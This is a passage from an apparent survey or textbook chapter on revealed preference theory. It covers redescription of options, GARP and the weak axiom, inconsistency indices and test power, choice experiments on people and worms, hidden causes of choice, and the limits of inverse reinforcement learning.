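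Labelling each option with its date has the same effect as letting tastes change, because a utility function over dated fruit can rank the fruit differently each day. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) shows that including the menu in each option's description also makes it logically impossible to violate the consistency conditions. But some redescriptions are reasonable, and few people would call the diner inconsistent for wanting stew only in cold weather.

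### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen gave examples in which the menu itself affects how an agent sees an option. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes one of them at length. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the bowl or take nothing, and politely takes nothing. If the bowl had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. These choices break a very weak consistency condition: if an agent chooses an option from a menu, removing some other option should not make the agent reject it. Any agent that maximises a utility function without ties satisfies this condition.

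In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1957. A diner who can order steak or fish chooses fish. On learning that the restaurant also serves snails and frog's legs, the diner switches to steak, because in the diner's experience only good restaurants serve those dishes.

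Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the diner's case from the apple case. The diner wants a well-cooked steak, which we can describe without mentioning the menu, and the longer menu is only evidence about the cooking. The guest's rule against taking the last apple refers to the menu itself, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the bowl.

Games can produce the same pattern. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a game in which a player should choose A when A, B and C are available, but C when only A and C are. Removing B changes what the opponent expects and therefore how they play. A's payoff falls from 2 to 0, so C, with a payoff of 1, becomes the better choice. The player wants the highest payoff in both cases, but their choices look inconsistent in a record that lists only their own moves.

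Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". He argues that we have to refer to something outside choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms, to judge whether they are consistent.

Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile Sen's examples with the theory by removing from each menu whatever a norm forbids. With one apple in the bowl, the polite guest's menu contains only "nothing", so a ranking that puts an apple above nothing fits both choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. A guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango but leave the last pear. They also point out that economists can redescribe the choice this way only if they already know that the guest cares about the norm, which is the kind of outside information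 Sen said economists needed.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a more general method, in which the observer decides when taking the same option from two menus counts as the same act. If it always counts as the same act, the method is the ordinary test, and if it never does, every record of choices passes. Useful descriptions lie somewhere between these extremes, but the observer cannot tell where from the choices alone.

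### When two options count as the same

Philosophers have proposed rules to limit redescription. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, assess three of them, using a classification by the philosopher Lara Buchak.

John Broome's rule treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness is a reason to distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two, but the date alone is usually no reason to distinguish Monday's apple from Tuesday's. James Dreier objected that a reason that could justify a choice may not be the agent's own. The rule would excuse a guest who cares nothing for manners and chooses erratically, just as it excuses a polite one.

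Dreier's alternative treats two outcomes as different only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. We could ask the guest about the apple, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that asking would settle more complicated cases, such as whether winning nothing in one lottery feels different from winning nothing in another. The rule is also circular for economists who rely on choices alone, because they need a list of options to infer preferences and would need those preferences to write the list.

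Philip Pettit's rule distinguishes outcomes by the properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this differs in practice from Dreier's rule, since those properties are the agent's reasons for their preferences. They favour Dreier's rule but would use Broome's when asking the agent is impractical or the context makes the reason obvious.

These rules leave another problem unsolved. After redescription, the guest's menus have no apples in common, so the choices neither violate the consistency condition nor support it. Baccelli and Mongin therefore ask whether a redescription can become part of a developed theory that explains the choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing their paper, suggests restricting the utility function instead. For example, we might assume that a guest's utility depends only on the type of fruit and whether it is the last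 of its kind. If the guest refuses the last apple on Monday but takes it on Tuesday, we can again count the choices as a violation, provided we rule out indifference.

### What a violation refutes and what a pass supports

When a record of choices violates GARP, at least one of three claims is false: that the agent maximised a single, unchanging utility function, that its preferences were locally non-satiated, and that the economist correctly identified the options and menus. The violation doesn't show which one is false. Philosophers of science call this general difficulty the Duhem–Quine thesis.

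Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the maximisation hypothesis by itself. An observer can describe the options in infinitely many ways and cannot rule them all out without controlling every conceivable feature of the setting. They are right, but as they acknowledge, arguably every empirical test has this limitation. Economists can still look for evidence about each assumption separately. If politeness explains why the guest left the last apple, for instance, the guest should take it when eating alone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that the choices are incoherent if the economist's information about the agent's concerns is correct and complete.

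Dasgupta and colleagues add that passing the test cannot verify the maximisation hypothesis either, because the observer may have described the options wrongly. Suppose a customer chooses tea in a blue cup over coffee on Monday, then chooses coffee over tea in a white cup on Tuesday. If the observer treats the two teas as different options, the choices look consistent. But if the customer doesn't care about cups and is never indifferent between tea and coffee, the choices are inconsistent.

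Even with the right description, choices may pass only because the record is too short to reveal a violation. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) compares a shopper whose ten purchases pass to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing every answer. A pass establishes only that some utility function fits these choices under this description. Later purchases can overturn a pass but not a violation.

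### Choices the agent never made

A complete record, covering every menu the agent might face, would settle the disposition claim. It would also fill gaps in the ranking. The functions U and V fitted the same three purchases but ranked (1,6) and (3,3) differently, and a direct choice between these bundles, with ties ruled out, would show which function was wrong. But even a complete record would not settle the mechanism claim or show which descriptions of the options match the agent's concerns. And if the agent chooses one thing at a time, we could collect such a record only by assuming that its preferences stay the same throughout.

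Collecting more choices does not always bring us closer to the agent's complete ranking. *Preference Identification* (2018) shows that a ranking fitted to a large finite record can remain far from the true one, even when an infinite list of choices would determine it exactly. Theorists often rely on continuity, roughly the assumption that tiny changes in two options do not reverse a strict preference between them. An infinite list can contain choices between options ever closer to two options x and y, and continuity then lets us infer how the agent ranks x and y themselves. A finite list cannot get ever closer, so it may fail to rule out the opposite ranking. The paper also gives conditions under which the fitted rankings approach the true one, and *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives a broad condition of this kind for choices between pairs of options.

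### Choices that pass only the weak axiom

Some agents never contradict themselves between any two purchases but do across a cycle of three or more. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2022), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, show that an agent with several conflicting rankings can choose this way. In their model, the agent sorts its rankings into overlapping groups and prefers one option to another if all the rankings in at least one group favour it. Their example is a buyer comparing a Ford, a Subaru and a Toyota, with one group of rankings for fuel consumption, one for reliability and one for maintenance costs.

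Majority voting among three rankings is a simple example, with any two of the rankings forming a group. Suppose a shopper has these three:

- carrots, beans, peas
- beans, peas, carrots
- peas, carrots, beans

Two of the three put carrots above beans, two put beans above peas, and two put peas above carrots. The vegetable shopper's choices revealed this same cycle while satisfying the weak axiom.

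Aguiar and colleagues require every two groups to share at least one ranking. If every ranking in one group puts carrots above beans, the rankings in another group cannot all put beans above carrots, because the two groups share a ranking. They prove that a finite record satisfies the weak axiom, in a version that allows ties, exactly when a model of this kind fits it. Without this requirement, the model could fit any record, because each purchase could have its own group with a single utility function that need only fit that purchase.

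The weak axiom may give no prediction at all for a new purchase. Aguiar and colleagues discuss a record of three purchases of three goods, which we can again take to be carrots, beans and peas:

| Prices | Kilos bought | Spent | Cost of the other two baskets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1,5) | (4,1,1) | 22 | 13 and 25 |
| (5,4,1) | (1,4,1) | 22 | 13 and 25 |
| (1,5,4) | (1,1,4) | 22 | 13 and 25 |

These purchases satisfy the weak axiom, though they form a cycle. Now suppose each vegetable costs 10/3, the average of its three earlier prices, and the shopper again spends 22. Each earlier basket would now cost 20, so the new basket is strictly revealed preferred to all three, whatever it contains. To satisfy the weak axiom, it must have cost more than 22 at each of the earlier prices. But its cost at those prices must average exactly 22, because the new prices are their average. Every possible purchase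 therefore violates the weak axiom. This cannot happen with a record that passes GARP, because some continuous utility function fits the record, and such a function always has a best affordable bundle.

The weak axiom is enough to guarantee that a utility function exists when the record includes a choice from every menu of two or three options, a textbook result that Aguiar and colleagues cite. The majority voter shows why. Offered pairs, the voter chooses carrots over beans, beans over peas, and peas over carrots. Whatever the voter chooses from all three will contradict one of these choices. Choosing carrots, for example, would contradict the choice of peas over carrots. The complete set of choices therefore violates the weak axiom.

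## Measuring inconsistency and the power of the test

A record of choices either passes or fails GARP. A shopper can fail for once turning down a bundle that was a penny cheaper, or for making contradictory purchases all year. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, note that records from both shops and laboratories often fail, so economists want to know how badly a record fails. They also want to know how easily it could have failed, since a pass means little if almost any choices would have passed.

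### Three scores

The most common score is the efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. (Its full name is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI.) To calculate it, the economist repeats the GARP test but ignores bundles that were only slightly cheaper than the purchase. With a margin of 10%, a purchase costing 10 is revealed preferred only to bundles that would have cost 9 or less. In general, the economist picks a fraction $e$ and counts $x^t$ as revealed preferred to $y$ only if

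$$p^t\cdot y \le e\,(p^t\cdot x^t).$$

Lowering $e$ removes comparisons, and the record passes the test once enough are removed. The efficiency index is the largest fraction $e$ at which it passes.

The shopper who bought (4,2) at prices (2,1) and (2,4) at prices (1,2) spent 10 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 8. At $e=0.9$ the reduced budget is 9, still more than the other bundle costs, so each bundle is revealed strictly preferred to the other and the record fails. At $e=0.8$ the reduced budget is 8, exactly the cost of the other bundle, so neither preference is strict and the record passes. The efficiency index is therefore 0.8.

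Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, explains it in terms of upgrades. By buying (4,2) when (2,4) was 2 cheaper, the shopper showed that having (4,2) instead of (2,4) was worth at least 2. The next week's purchase showed that the opposite swap was worth at least 2 as well. A trader who made both swaps at those prices would gain 4 and leave the shopper with the original bundle, as in the tea, coffee and water trades. The index expresses this gain as a share of what the shopper spent:

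$$\frac{(10-8)+(10-8)}{10+10}=\frac{4}{20}=20\%.$$

A longer record can contain many loops, and economists usually report the mean or median index of all the loops that violate GARP. The chain method can test a record without listing its loops, but the exact average depends on every loop that violates GARP. Kader cites a 2013 proof that no fast method can calculate this average for every record unless P = NP. Kader instead estimates it by putting the purchases in random order many times, collecting a manageable set of loops from each ordering, and weighting them to correct for the overrepresentation of short loops.

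The Houtman-Maks index (1985) is the largest number of purchases that together satisfy GARP. For the bread and wine shopper, it is one out of two. The index ignores the sums of money involved, so a purchase that causes a tiny violation counts as much as one that causes a large violation.

These scores can disagree. In an example from *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021), with the quantities multiplied by ten, a shopper buys (4,8) at prices (0.5,1) one week and (10,0) at prices (1,0.5) the next. Each purchase costs 10, but the second bundle would have cost 5 in the first week, and the first would have cost 8 in the second. The efficiency index reflects only the smaller saving, 2 out of 10, because removing one link is enough to break a loop. The money pump index adds the two savings, giving 7 out of 20.

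| Record | Efficiency index | Money pump index | Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and wine: (4,2), then (2,4) | 0.8 | 20% | 1 of 2 |
| Echenique's example | 0.8 | 35% | 1 of 2 |
| Carrots, then beans, then peas | 0.5 | 50% | 2 of 3 |

The vegetable shopper is the least consistent of the three on the first two scores and the most consistent on the last.

A record can violate GARP and still have an efficiency index of 1. Chen and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys bread and wine in quantities (4,4) at prices (2,1) one week and (2,5) at prices (1,2) the next, spending 12 each time. In the first week (2,5) would have cost 9, so (4,4) is strictly revealed preferred to it. In the second week (4,4) would have cost exactly 12, so (2,5) is weakly revealed preferred to (4,4), and the record violates GARP. But if the budgets are reduced by any amount, the shopper can no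 longer afford (4,4) in the second week and the violation disappears, so the efficiency index is 1. The money pump index for the same record is 3 out of 24, or 12.5%. If the shopper had bought slightly less bread and slightly more wine in the first week, the record would have satisfied GARP and the money pump index would have been zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that no score can both reserve its perfect mark for records that pass GARP and change only slightly whenever the data change slightly. They also show that if a record fails GARP but has an efficiency index of 1, arbitrarily small changes to the purchases would make it pass.

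### The dispute over the efficiency index

Many studies describe a shopper with a score of 0.8 as wasting 20% of their income. Echenique objects that money is wasted only if less of it could have achieved the same goal, and these studies don't specify the goal. It cannot be the utility the shopper was maximising, because no utility function fits the choices. If the goal was to obtain the same bundles, the shopper in Echenique's example could have bought each in the other week. They would have cost 13 instead of 20, a saving of 35%.

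Echenique also objects to using the index to rank people by how rational they are. Suppose Alice and Bob each make ten purchases, and each has the same two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the first set nine times and the second once, while Bob alternates between them. With the prices Echenique chooses, both score 0.8, because a single clash between the two sets of tastes is enough to determine the index. The Houtman-Maks index separates them, because nine of Alice's purchases are consistent with each other but only five of Bob's are.

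In another of Echenique's examples, a shopper with less stable tastes has a higher efficiency index. The shopper buys only the first two of four goods in one week and only the last two in the next. If the shopper splits the money evenly between the two goods each week, the index is about 0.42. If the shopper spends it all on one of them each week, the index is 0.5, even though the straight-line distance between the two weeks' budget shares is larger. This example is less convincing than Alice and Bob because the result depends on how we measure distance. The two weeks have no goods in common in either case, so the absolute differences between the budget shares add up to the same total.

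Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the score can be clearly interpreted as a measure of overspending. If the score is 0.8, then under every continuous and increasing utility function, the shopper could have saved about 20% or more on at least one purchase while reaching the same utility. Under at least one of these functions, the shopper could not have saved more than about 20% on any purchase.

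We can check this with bread and wine. Suppose the utility of $x$ loaves and $y$ bottles is the smaller of $2x+y$ and $x+2y$. Both bundles then have a utility of 8, and each week the shopper spent 10 when the other bundle would have given the same utility for 8. In total, the shopper overspent by 4 out of 20. Now suppose utility is instead the smaller of $2x+y$ and $20x+40y-150$. The first purchase was then the best available and the second cost 2.10 more than necessary, so the shopper overspent by only 2.10 out of 20. The efficiency index thus describes the worst single purchase, under the utility function that makes this worst case as mild as possible. It does not give the share of income that the shopper wasted.

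Echenique recommends this wording too, so the two sides disagree less about what the number means than they seem to. But the reply does not resolve the objection to ranking people, since Alice and Bob still have the same score.

*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) favours the overspending interpretation over one based on changing preferences, on the grounds that it relies only on what economists can observe. The calculation does use only observable data, but the utility a shopper was aiming for is as hard to observe as a change of taste. Polisson and Quah acknowledge that shoppers differ in this respect from firms, whose output economists can measure. *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (Dziewulski, 2021) links the index to a third interpretation, in which people choose inconsistently because they cannot tell similar options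 apart.

### Power

Some records of purchases cannot fail the test. Suppose bread and wine both cost 1 every week, and a shopper spends 10 in the first week and 20 in the second. The second week's purchases would have cost 20 in the first week, more than the shopper's budget of 10, so no loop can form. The same is true whenever one budget lies entirely inside the other and the shopper spends all the money, so only budgets that cross can produce a violation.

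The power of a test is the probability that it rejects data produced by a specified alternative. Economists often use an alternative that Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987, in which a shopper chooses at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely.

We can calculate the power by hand for the bread and wine budgets. At prices (2,1), a shopper with 10 to spend can buy up to five loaves, and the two budget lines cross at three and a third loaves. Only a bundle with more bread than that would also have been affordable in the second week, and a random shopper buys such a bundle a third of the time. Likewise, a third of random purchases in the second week would have been affordable in the first. A violation requires both purchases to be of this kind, so the test has a power of one in nine, or 11%. The average efficiency index of a random shopper on these two budgets is 0.98.

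Bronars built on Gary Becker's 1962 paper *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*. Becker argued that people who choose at random still obey the law of demand on average: they buy less of a good when its price rises. Random shoppers with 10 to spend on bread at 1 a loaf buy anything from no loaves to ten, and average five. If the price rises to 2, they can afford at most five loaves and average two and a half. A fall in sales when prices rise is therefore not evidence that anyone is maximising utility.

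The average purchases of a large random crowd also satisfy GARP. On average, random shoppers spend half their money on each good, as a shopper with the utility function $x\times y$ would. An economist who tested only the averages would find no inconsistency, however erratic the individual shoppers were.

A test with high power against random choice may still have low power against other kinds of inconsistency. Echenique describes two pairs of budgets for three goods that differ only in which goods are cheap. Simulations of random choice cannot distinguish between the pairs, but a shopper who switches between two sets of tastes scores about 0.2 on one and commits no violations on the other.

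### Experiments on people and worms

*Garp for kids*, by Berry, Harbaugh and Krause, compared 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and college students. Even the 7-year-olds satisfied the revealed preference axioms considerably more often than random choosers would. The 11-year-olds did better, and the students did no better than the 11-year-olds. Mathematical ability did not predict consistency. Random choosers would satisfy the axioms on the experiment's 11 budgets only 6% of the time, according to a simulation in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023).

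James Andreoni and John Miller used GARP to study giving by treating money for oneself and money for another person as two goods. A blog post, *Revealed preference, WARP, SARP and GARP*, describes two of their questions. In one, subjects divide 60 tokens, each worth a dollar to whoever gets it. In the other, they divide 40 tokens, each worth a dollar if they keep it and three dollars if they pass it on. Someone who gives away all 60 and then keeps all 40 violates GARP, with an efficiency index of 0.67. Someone who gives everything away both times passes, as does someone who keeps everything both times, because GARP requires only that people be consistent in how generous they are. Random choosers can do badly in such experiments. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, which tested doctors' giving, 25,000 simulated random choosers had an average efficiency index of 0.60.

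In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, subjects divided points between a blue and a red account along a budget line the computer drew at random. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. The subjects' average efficiency index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated random choosers, all of whom violated GARP. Of the real subjects, 22.8% never violated GARP. Their average Houtman-Maks index across the full sample was 22.4 out of 25.

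People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier. Choi and colleagues compared households using the score of whoever managed the finances. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding income from earlier years hardly changed the estimate, although it was fairly imprecise, with 517 households in the main sample. Choi and colleagues interpret the link as evidence of a general ability to make decisions. But the experiment did not change anyone's consistency, so it cannot show that greater consistency makes people wealthier.

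A perfect score in the Dutch experiment also need not mean good decisions. A subject who puts every point into the blue account in every round scores 1, because utility could be the number of blue points. Yet whenever blue points cost more than red ones, the subject could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing red. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each subject's record, with the two accounts swapped, and ran the test again. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

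Violations are also common in supermarket data. Kader analyses 494 households' purchases of 375 grocery goods over 26 weeks and reports that 396 households violated GARP. Among those households, the money pump index averaged about 6%, and the highest was 28%.

Katzen and colleagues tested *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. They held each worm between two streams of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, and counted the pumps of its throat as it fed from each. Diluting a stream was like raising a price, because the worm needed more pumps to swallow the same number of bacteria. Average consumption satisfied GARP on all seven budgets, but random choices would have passed this test 87% of the time. They then used a curve fitted to the data to predict what worms would choose on the 11 budgets from the experiment with children. The predicted choices contained no violations of GARP, but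 no worm made those choices.

Each worm also faced only one budget, so the experiment could not show whether any individual worm was consistent. The average choices of a large group would pass the test even if every member chose at random. The worms were not choosing at random, because they devoted a larger share of their pumps to a food as it became relatively cheaper. But an animal could respond to price and food quality in this way without being consistent from one choice to the next.

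### What a score of 0.95 shows

Varian suggested treating people with an efficiency index of at least 0.95 as utility maximisers. He chose the number for "sentimental reasons", because it is familiar from statistical tests, and acknowledged that it had no real basis. In the Dutch experiment, 45.2% of subjects scored above 0.95.

A score of 0.95 means that some continuous and increasing utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as every bundle that was more than about 5% cheaper. It does not mean that 95% of the choices were consistent, or that there is a 95% chance that the person maximises utility.

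How impressive the score is depends on the budgets. On the two bread and wine budgets, 91% of random shoppers would score at least 0.95. On the 25 budgets in the Dutch experiment, only about 5% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.925. Adding purchases to a record can lower the score but never raise it, so scores from experiments of different lengths are hard to compare. In an earlier experiment at Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954 over 50 budgets, outscoring the Dutch subjects on a more demanding test. A higher score on fewer budgets might only reflect an easier test. This caution applies to the average of more than 0.997 that *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports for GPT-3.5 on tasks with two goods and relatively few budgets.

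Even on demanding budgets, a score of 0.95 rules out little beyond random choice. Choi and colleagues also simulated people who maximise a utility function but make mistakes, with a mistake less likely the more utility it loses. Someone like that could score 0.95, but so could someone whose tastes change slightly from one purchase to the next, and we cannot tell the two apart by the score alone.

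## How costs, biases, history and learning appear in choice data

A hidden cause is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the choice data, such as a switching cost, a bias, past experience or a changed belief. When there is a hidden cause, a test of utility maximisation can turn out in three ways. The choices may pass because the fitted utility function includes the cause's effect, which then looks like a preference. The choices may fail, but the test cannot show why. Or the cause may have no effect on the data, because it did not change what the agent chose from any of the recorded menus.

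### The cost of moving desks

An office worker values desk A and desk B at 10 each. Moving between them takes time and trouble, which the worker counts as a loss of 3. The employer offers a bonus worth 1 for moving. The worker starts at desk A and stays there, because staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 10 + 1 − 3 = 8. The next year the worker starts at desk B, is offered the same bonus to move to desk A, and stays again.

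Suppose an observer records the options and the choices, but not where the worker was sitting:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| A, or B plus 1 | A |
| B, or A plus 1 | B |

Anyone who likes money ranks B plus 1 strictly above B. The worker chose A over B plus 1, so A must rank strictly above B. By the same reasoning, the second choice puts B strictly above A. Writing ≽ for "at least as good as" and ≻ for "strictly better than", the full cycle is

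$$A \succeq B{+}1 \succ B \succeq A{+}1 \succ A.$$

No utility function that rises with money can fit these choices. (Without the assumption about money there is no cycle, because the two menus have no option in common.)

The violation disappears if the observer records the starting desk. The options are then "stay at A", "move from A to B for 1" and so on, and a single utility function, 10 plus any bonus minus 3 for moving, fits both choices. But this fit is little evidence that the agent maximises utility, because any two choices would pass the test under the new descriptions, as with the dated fruit.

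To make the test informative again, the observer can assume that utility is the value of the desk plus the bonus, minus a fixed cost if the worker moves. A worwho leaves desk A for a bonus of 5 but refuses 6 would then violate the theory. The observer could also measure the cost. Suppose the worker leaves A only for bonuses above $x$, and leaves B only for bonuses above $y$. The cost of moving is then $(x+y)/2$, and A is worth $(x-y)/2$ more than B. Here $x$ and $y$ are both 3, so the cost is 3 and the desks are equally good. This calculation assumes that moving costs the same in both directions. If A were worth 2 more than B, and it cost 1 to leave A and 5 to leave B, the worker would accept and refuse the same bonuses.

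The observer can also miss the same cost. If the worker starts at A every time, the observer sees only that they chose A over B plus 1, and will conclude that they like A better. A new employee without a desk has to set up at one or the other. If that costs 3 either way, the cost cancels out, and the employee takes B plus 1.

### Four explanations for the same choices

A moving cost is only one explanation for the two refusals. The worker might instead have a status quo bias, a tendency to overrate whatever one already has. In that case, the worker would have no moving cost but would overrate the current desk by 3. Habit could also explain both refusals. After months at a desk, the worker might be so used to it that it really is worth 3 more to them than to a newcomer.

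The worker might also have an incomplete preference, caring about both light and quiet but unable to weigh one against the other. Suppose A scores 10 for light and 7 for quiet, B scores 7 and 10, and each unit of money adds one point to both scores. The worker moves only if both scores improve. A worker at A therefore refuses B plus 1, because the quiet score would rise from 7 to 11 but the light score would fall from 10 to 8. A worker at B refuses A plus 1 because the quiet score would fall from 10 to 8.

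Raising the bonus doesn't tell these explanations apart, because all four workers refuse bonuses below 3 and accept bonuses above 3. Once the observer records the starting desk, the utility function with a moving cost fits all of them, including the worker who cannot rank the desks. A pass therefore does not show that the agent's preferences are complete. (Whether gaps in an agent's preferences expose it to losses is a separate question.)

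Other changes to the offer would separate the four causes, if only one is at work. Each column below shows what the worker does with a bonus of 1:

| Cause | Movers do all the work | Offer comes on the first day at the desk | Worker has no desk yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cost | moves | stays | takes B plus 1 |
| Status quo bias | stays | stays | takes B plus 1 |
| Habit | stays | moves | takes B plus 1 |
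| Incomplete preference | stays | stays | may take either |

The cause matters to an employer considering whether to make everyone move for a bonus of 1. A worker with a real moving cost would be worse off by 2, while one with status quo bias would be better off by 1. The worker with the incomplete preference would gain on one scale and lose on the other.

Hidden causes can also make choices look random. Suppose a hundred workers, fifty at each desk, may choose either desk without a bonus. All of them stay, and an observer who doesn't know where they started sees an even split. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey models built on this idea, in which agents follow a fixed rule but respond to something the observer cannot see. In the most common version, the probability of choosing option $a$ is

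$$P(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\sigma}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\sigma}},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the value of the option, including its later consequences, and $\sigma$ measures the influence of the unseen factors. This is called the softmax rule. Applied to the desks, it correctly implies that A and B are equally good. But the usual model also assumes that the unseen factors are drawn afresh for each choice, so it predicts that workers will keep swapping desks, when in fact they never move. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say that economists make it to keep the calculations manageable.

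### Misperception, learning and habit

Choices based on a constant misperception pass the test. Suppose a hiker has 12 to spend and wants as many calories as possible. Chocolate bars cost 2 and bags of nuts cost 3. Each contains 500 calories, but the hiker believes that a bag of nuts contains 1,000. The hiker buys four bags of nuts and gets 2,000 calories, when six bars would have supplied 3,000.

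If the hiker always shops this way, the purchases maximise the utility function (bars) + 2 × (bags), so they satisfy GARP and have an efficiency index of 1. Yet four bars would have supplied the same 2,000 calories for 8, so the hiker wasted a third of the money. The fitted function predicts the hiker's purchases correctly, but it represents a false belief about nuts as a taste for them.

The prediction fails once the hiker reads the label. On the next trip nuts cost 2.50 and bars still cost 2. The hiker now knows that bars are the cheaper source of calories and buys six for 12. Four bags of nuts would have cost only 10, so the bars are strictly revealed preferred to the nuts. On the first trip the hiker bought the nuts when six bars would have cost the same, so the nuts are revealed preferred to the bars. Together, these choices violate GARP. The record looks like that of someone who has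 stopped liking nuts, although the hiker wanted calories all along.

An agent may also choose something in order to learn about it. Suppose a canteen customer has ten days left and values tea at 3 a day. The customer has never tried coffee and thinks it is equally likely to be worth 5 or 0 a day. For a single day, tea is the better choice, since coffee averages 2.5. But a customer who tries coffee on the first day can keep drinking it if it's good, for a total of 50, or switch to tea if it isn't, for a total of 27. That averages 38.5, compared with 30 for drinking tea throughout. Half the time, a customer who does this will choose coffee once and then tea nine times, even though their goal never changed.

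Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. They first assume only that the learner's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the best one. But no method can reliably recover how good the other options are. For example, a customer who always orders tea loses nothing whether coffee is worth 2 or 0, so the customer's choices don't reveal which value is correct.

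Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for learners who follow the softmax rule and whose estimates approach the true values. An observer who knows how noisy the choices are can work out the gaps between the values from how often the learner chooses each option. For example, someone who settles into choosing tea over coffee three times out of four values tea more by $\sigma \ln 3$, or about $1.1\sigma$.

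Past consumption can change present taste as well as knowledge. Suppose tea is worth 2 to another customer, while coffee is worth 3 if they drank it the day before and 1 if they didn't. If they arrive without the habit, they drink tea every day while the canteen has it, and the record doesn't show that coffee is habit-forming. If tea runs out once, they have to drink coffee, and they choose it over tea from the next day on. The record now contains a reversal, which counts as a violation if we rule out indifference. If they arrive with the habit, they drink coffee from the start, and the observer records a taste for coffee.

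Choices also depend on how far ahead a customer plans. Over three days, a customer who starts without the habit would get 6 from drinking tea every day, but 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 from drinking coffee. A customer who plans ahead therefore takes coffee on the first day, while one with the same tastes who considers only today takes tea. Inferring tastes from choices therefore also requires knowing how people plan.

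### Separating what an agent wants from how it chooses

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers represent these goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent's policy specifies what it would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all of the agent's biases and mistakes.

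They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every choice. Even then, they prove, any reward function fits any policy. The proof takes one line: for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and follows the policy anyway. The canteen customer who takes tea if there is any, otherwise coffee, otherwise water, could be any of these agents:

| Reward for tea, coffee, water | Planner |
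|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | takes the drink with the highest reward |
| −3, −2, −1 | takes the drink with the lowest reward |
| 0, 0, 0 | follows the rule "tea, otherwise coffee, otherwise water" |

All three make the same choice from every menu, but their differences matter to someone who wants to help the customer. An assistant that accepted the second row and tried to maximise the reward would bring water.

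Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more lifelike example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his manner that his hand is stronger. Her rewards for the outcome would be exactly opposite in the two cases, yet she would call in both. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she pursues her goal sensibly.

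Economists who use Afriat's theorem avoid this problem by assuming that the planner always picks the best affordable bundle. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approximation is often acceptable, but they point out that a person's failure to achieve something doesn't show that they wanted to fail.

### Does simplicity help?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit the data equally well, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to describe an agent whose reward is always zero and whose planner follows the policy. This description is therefore about as simple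 as any that fits.

If a planner and reward function fit the policy, so does the opposite reward function with a planner that treats every reward as its negative. Reversing the signs also adds very little to the length of the description. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the agent with no reward, since following the policy directly takes no extra time.

These results show that simplicity does not rule out the unwanted descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the intended description, with recognisable human goals and biases, is more complex than the unwanted ones. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of the planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate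 than for wine.

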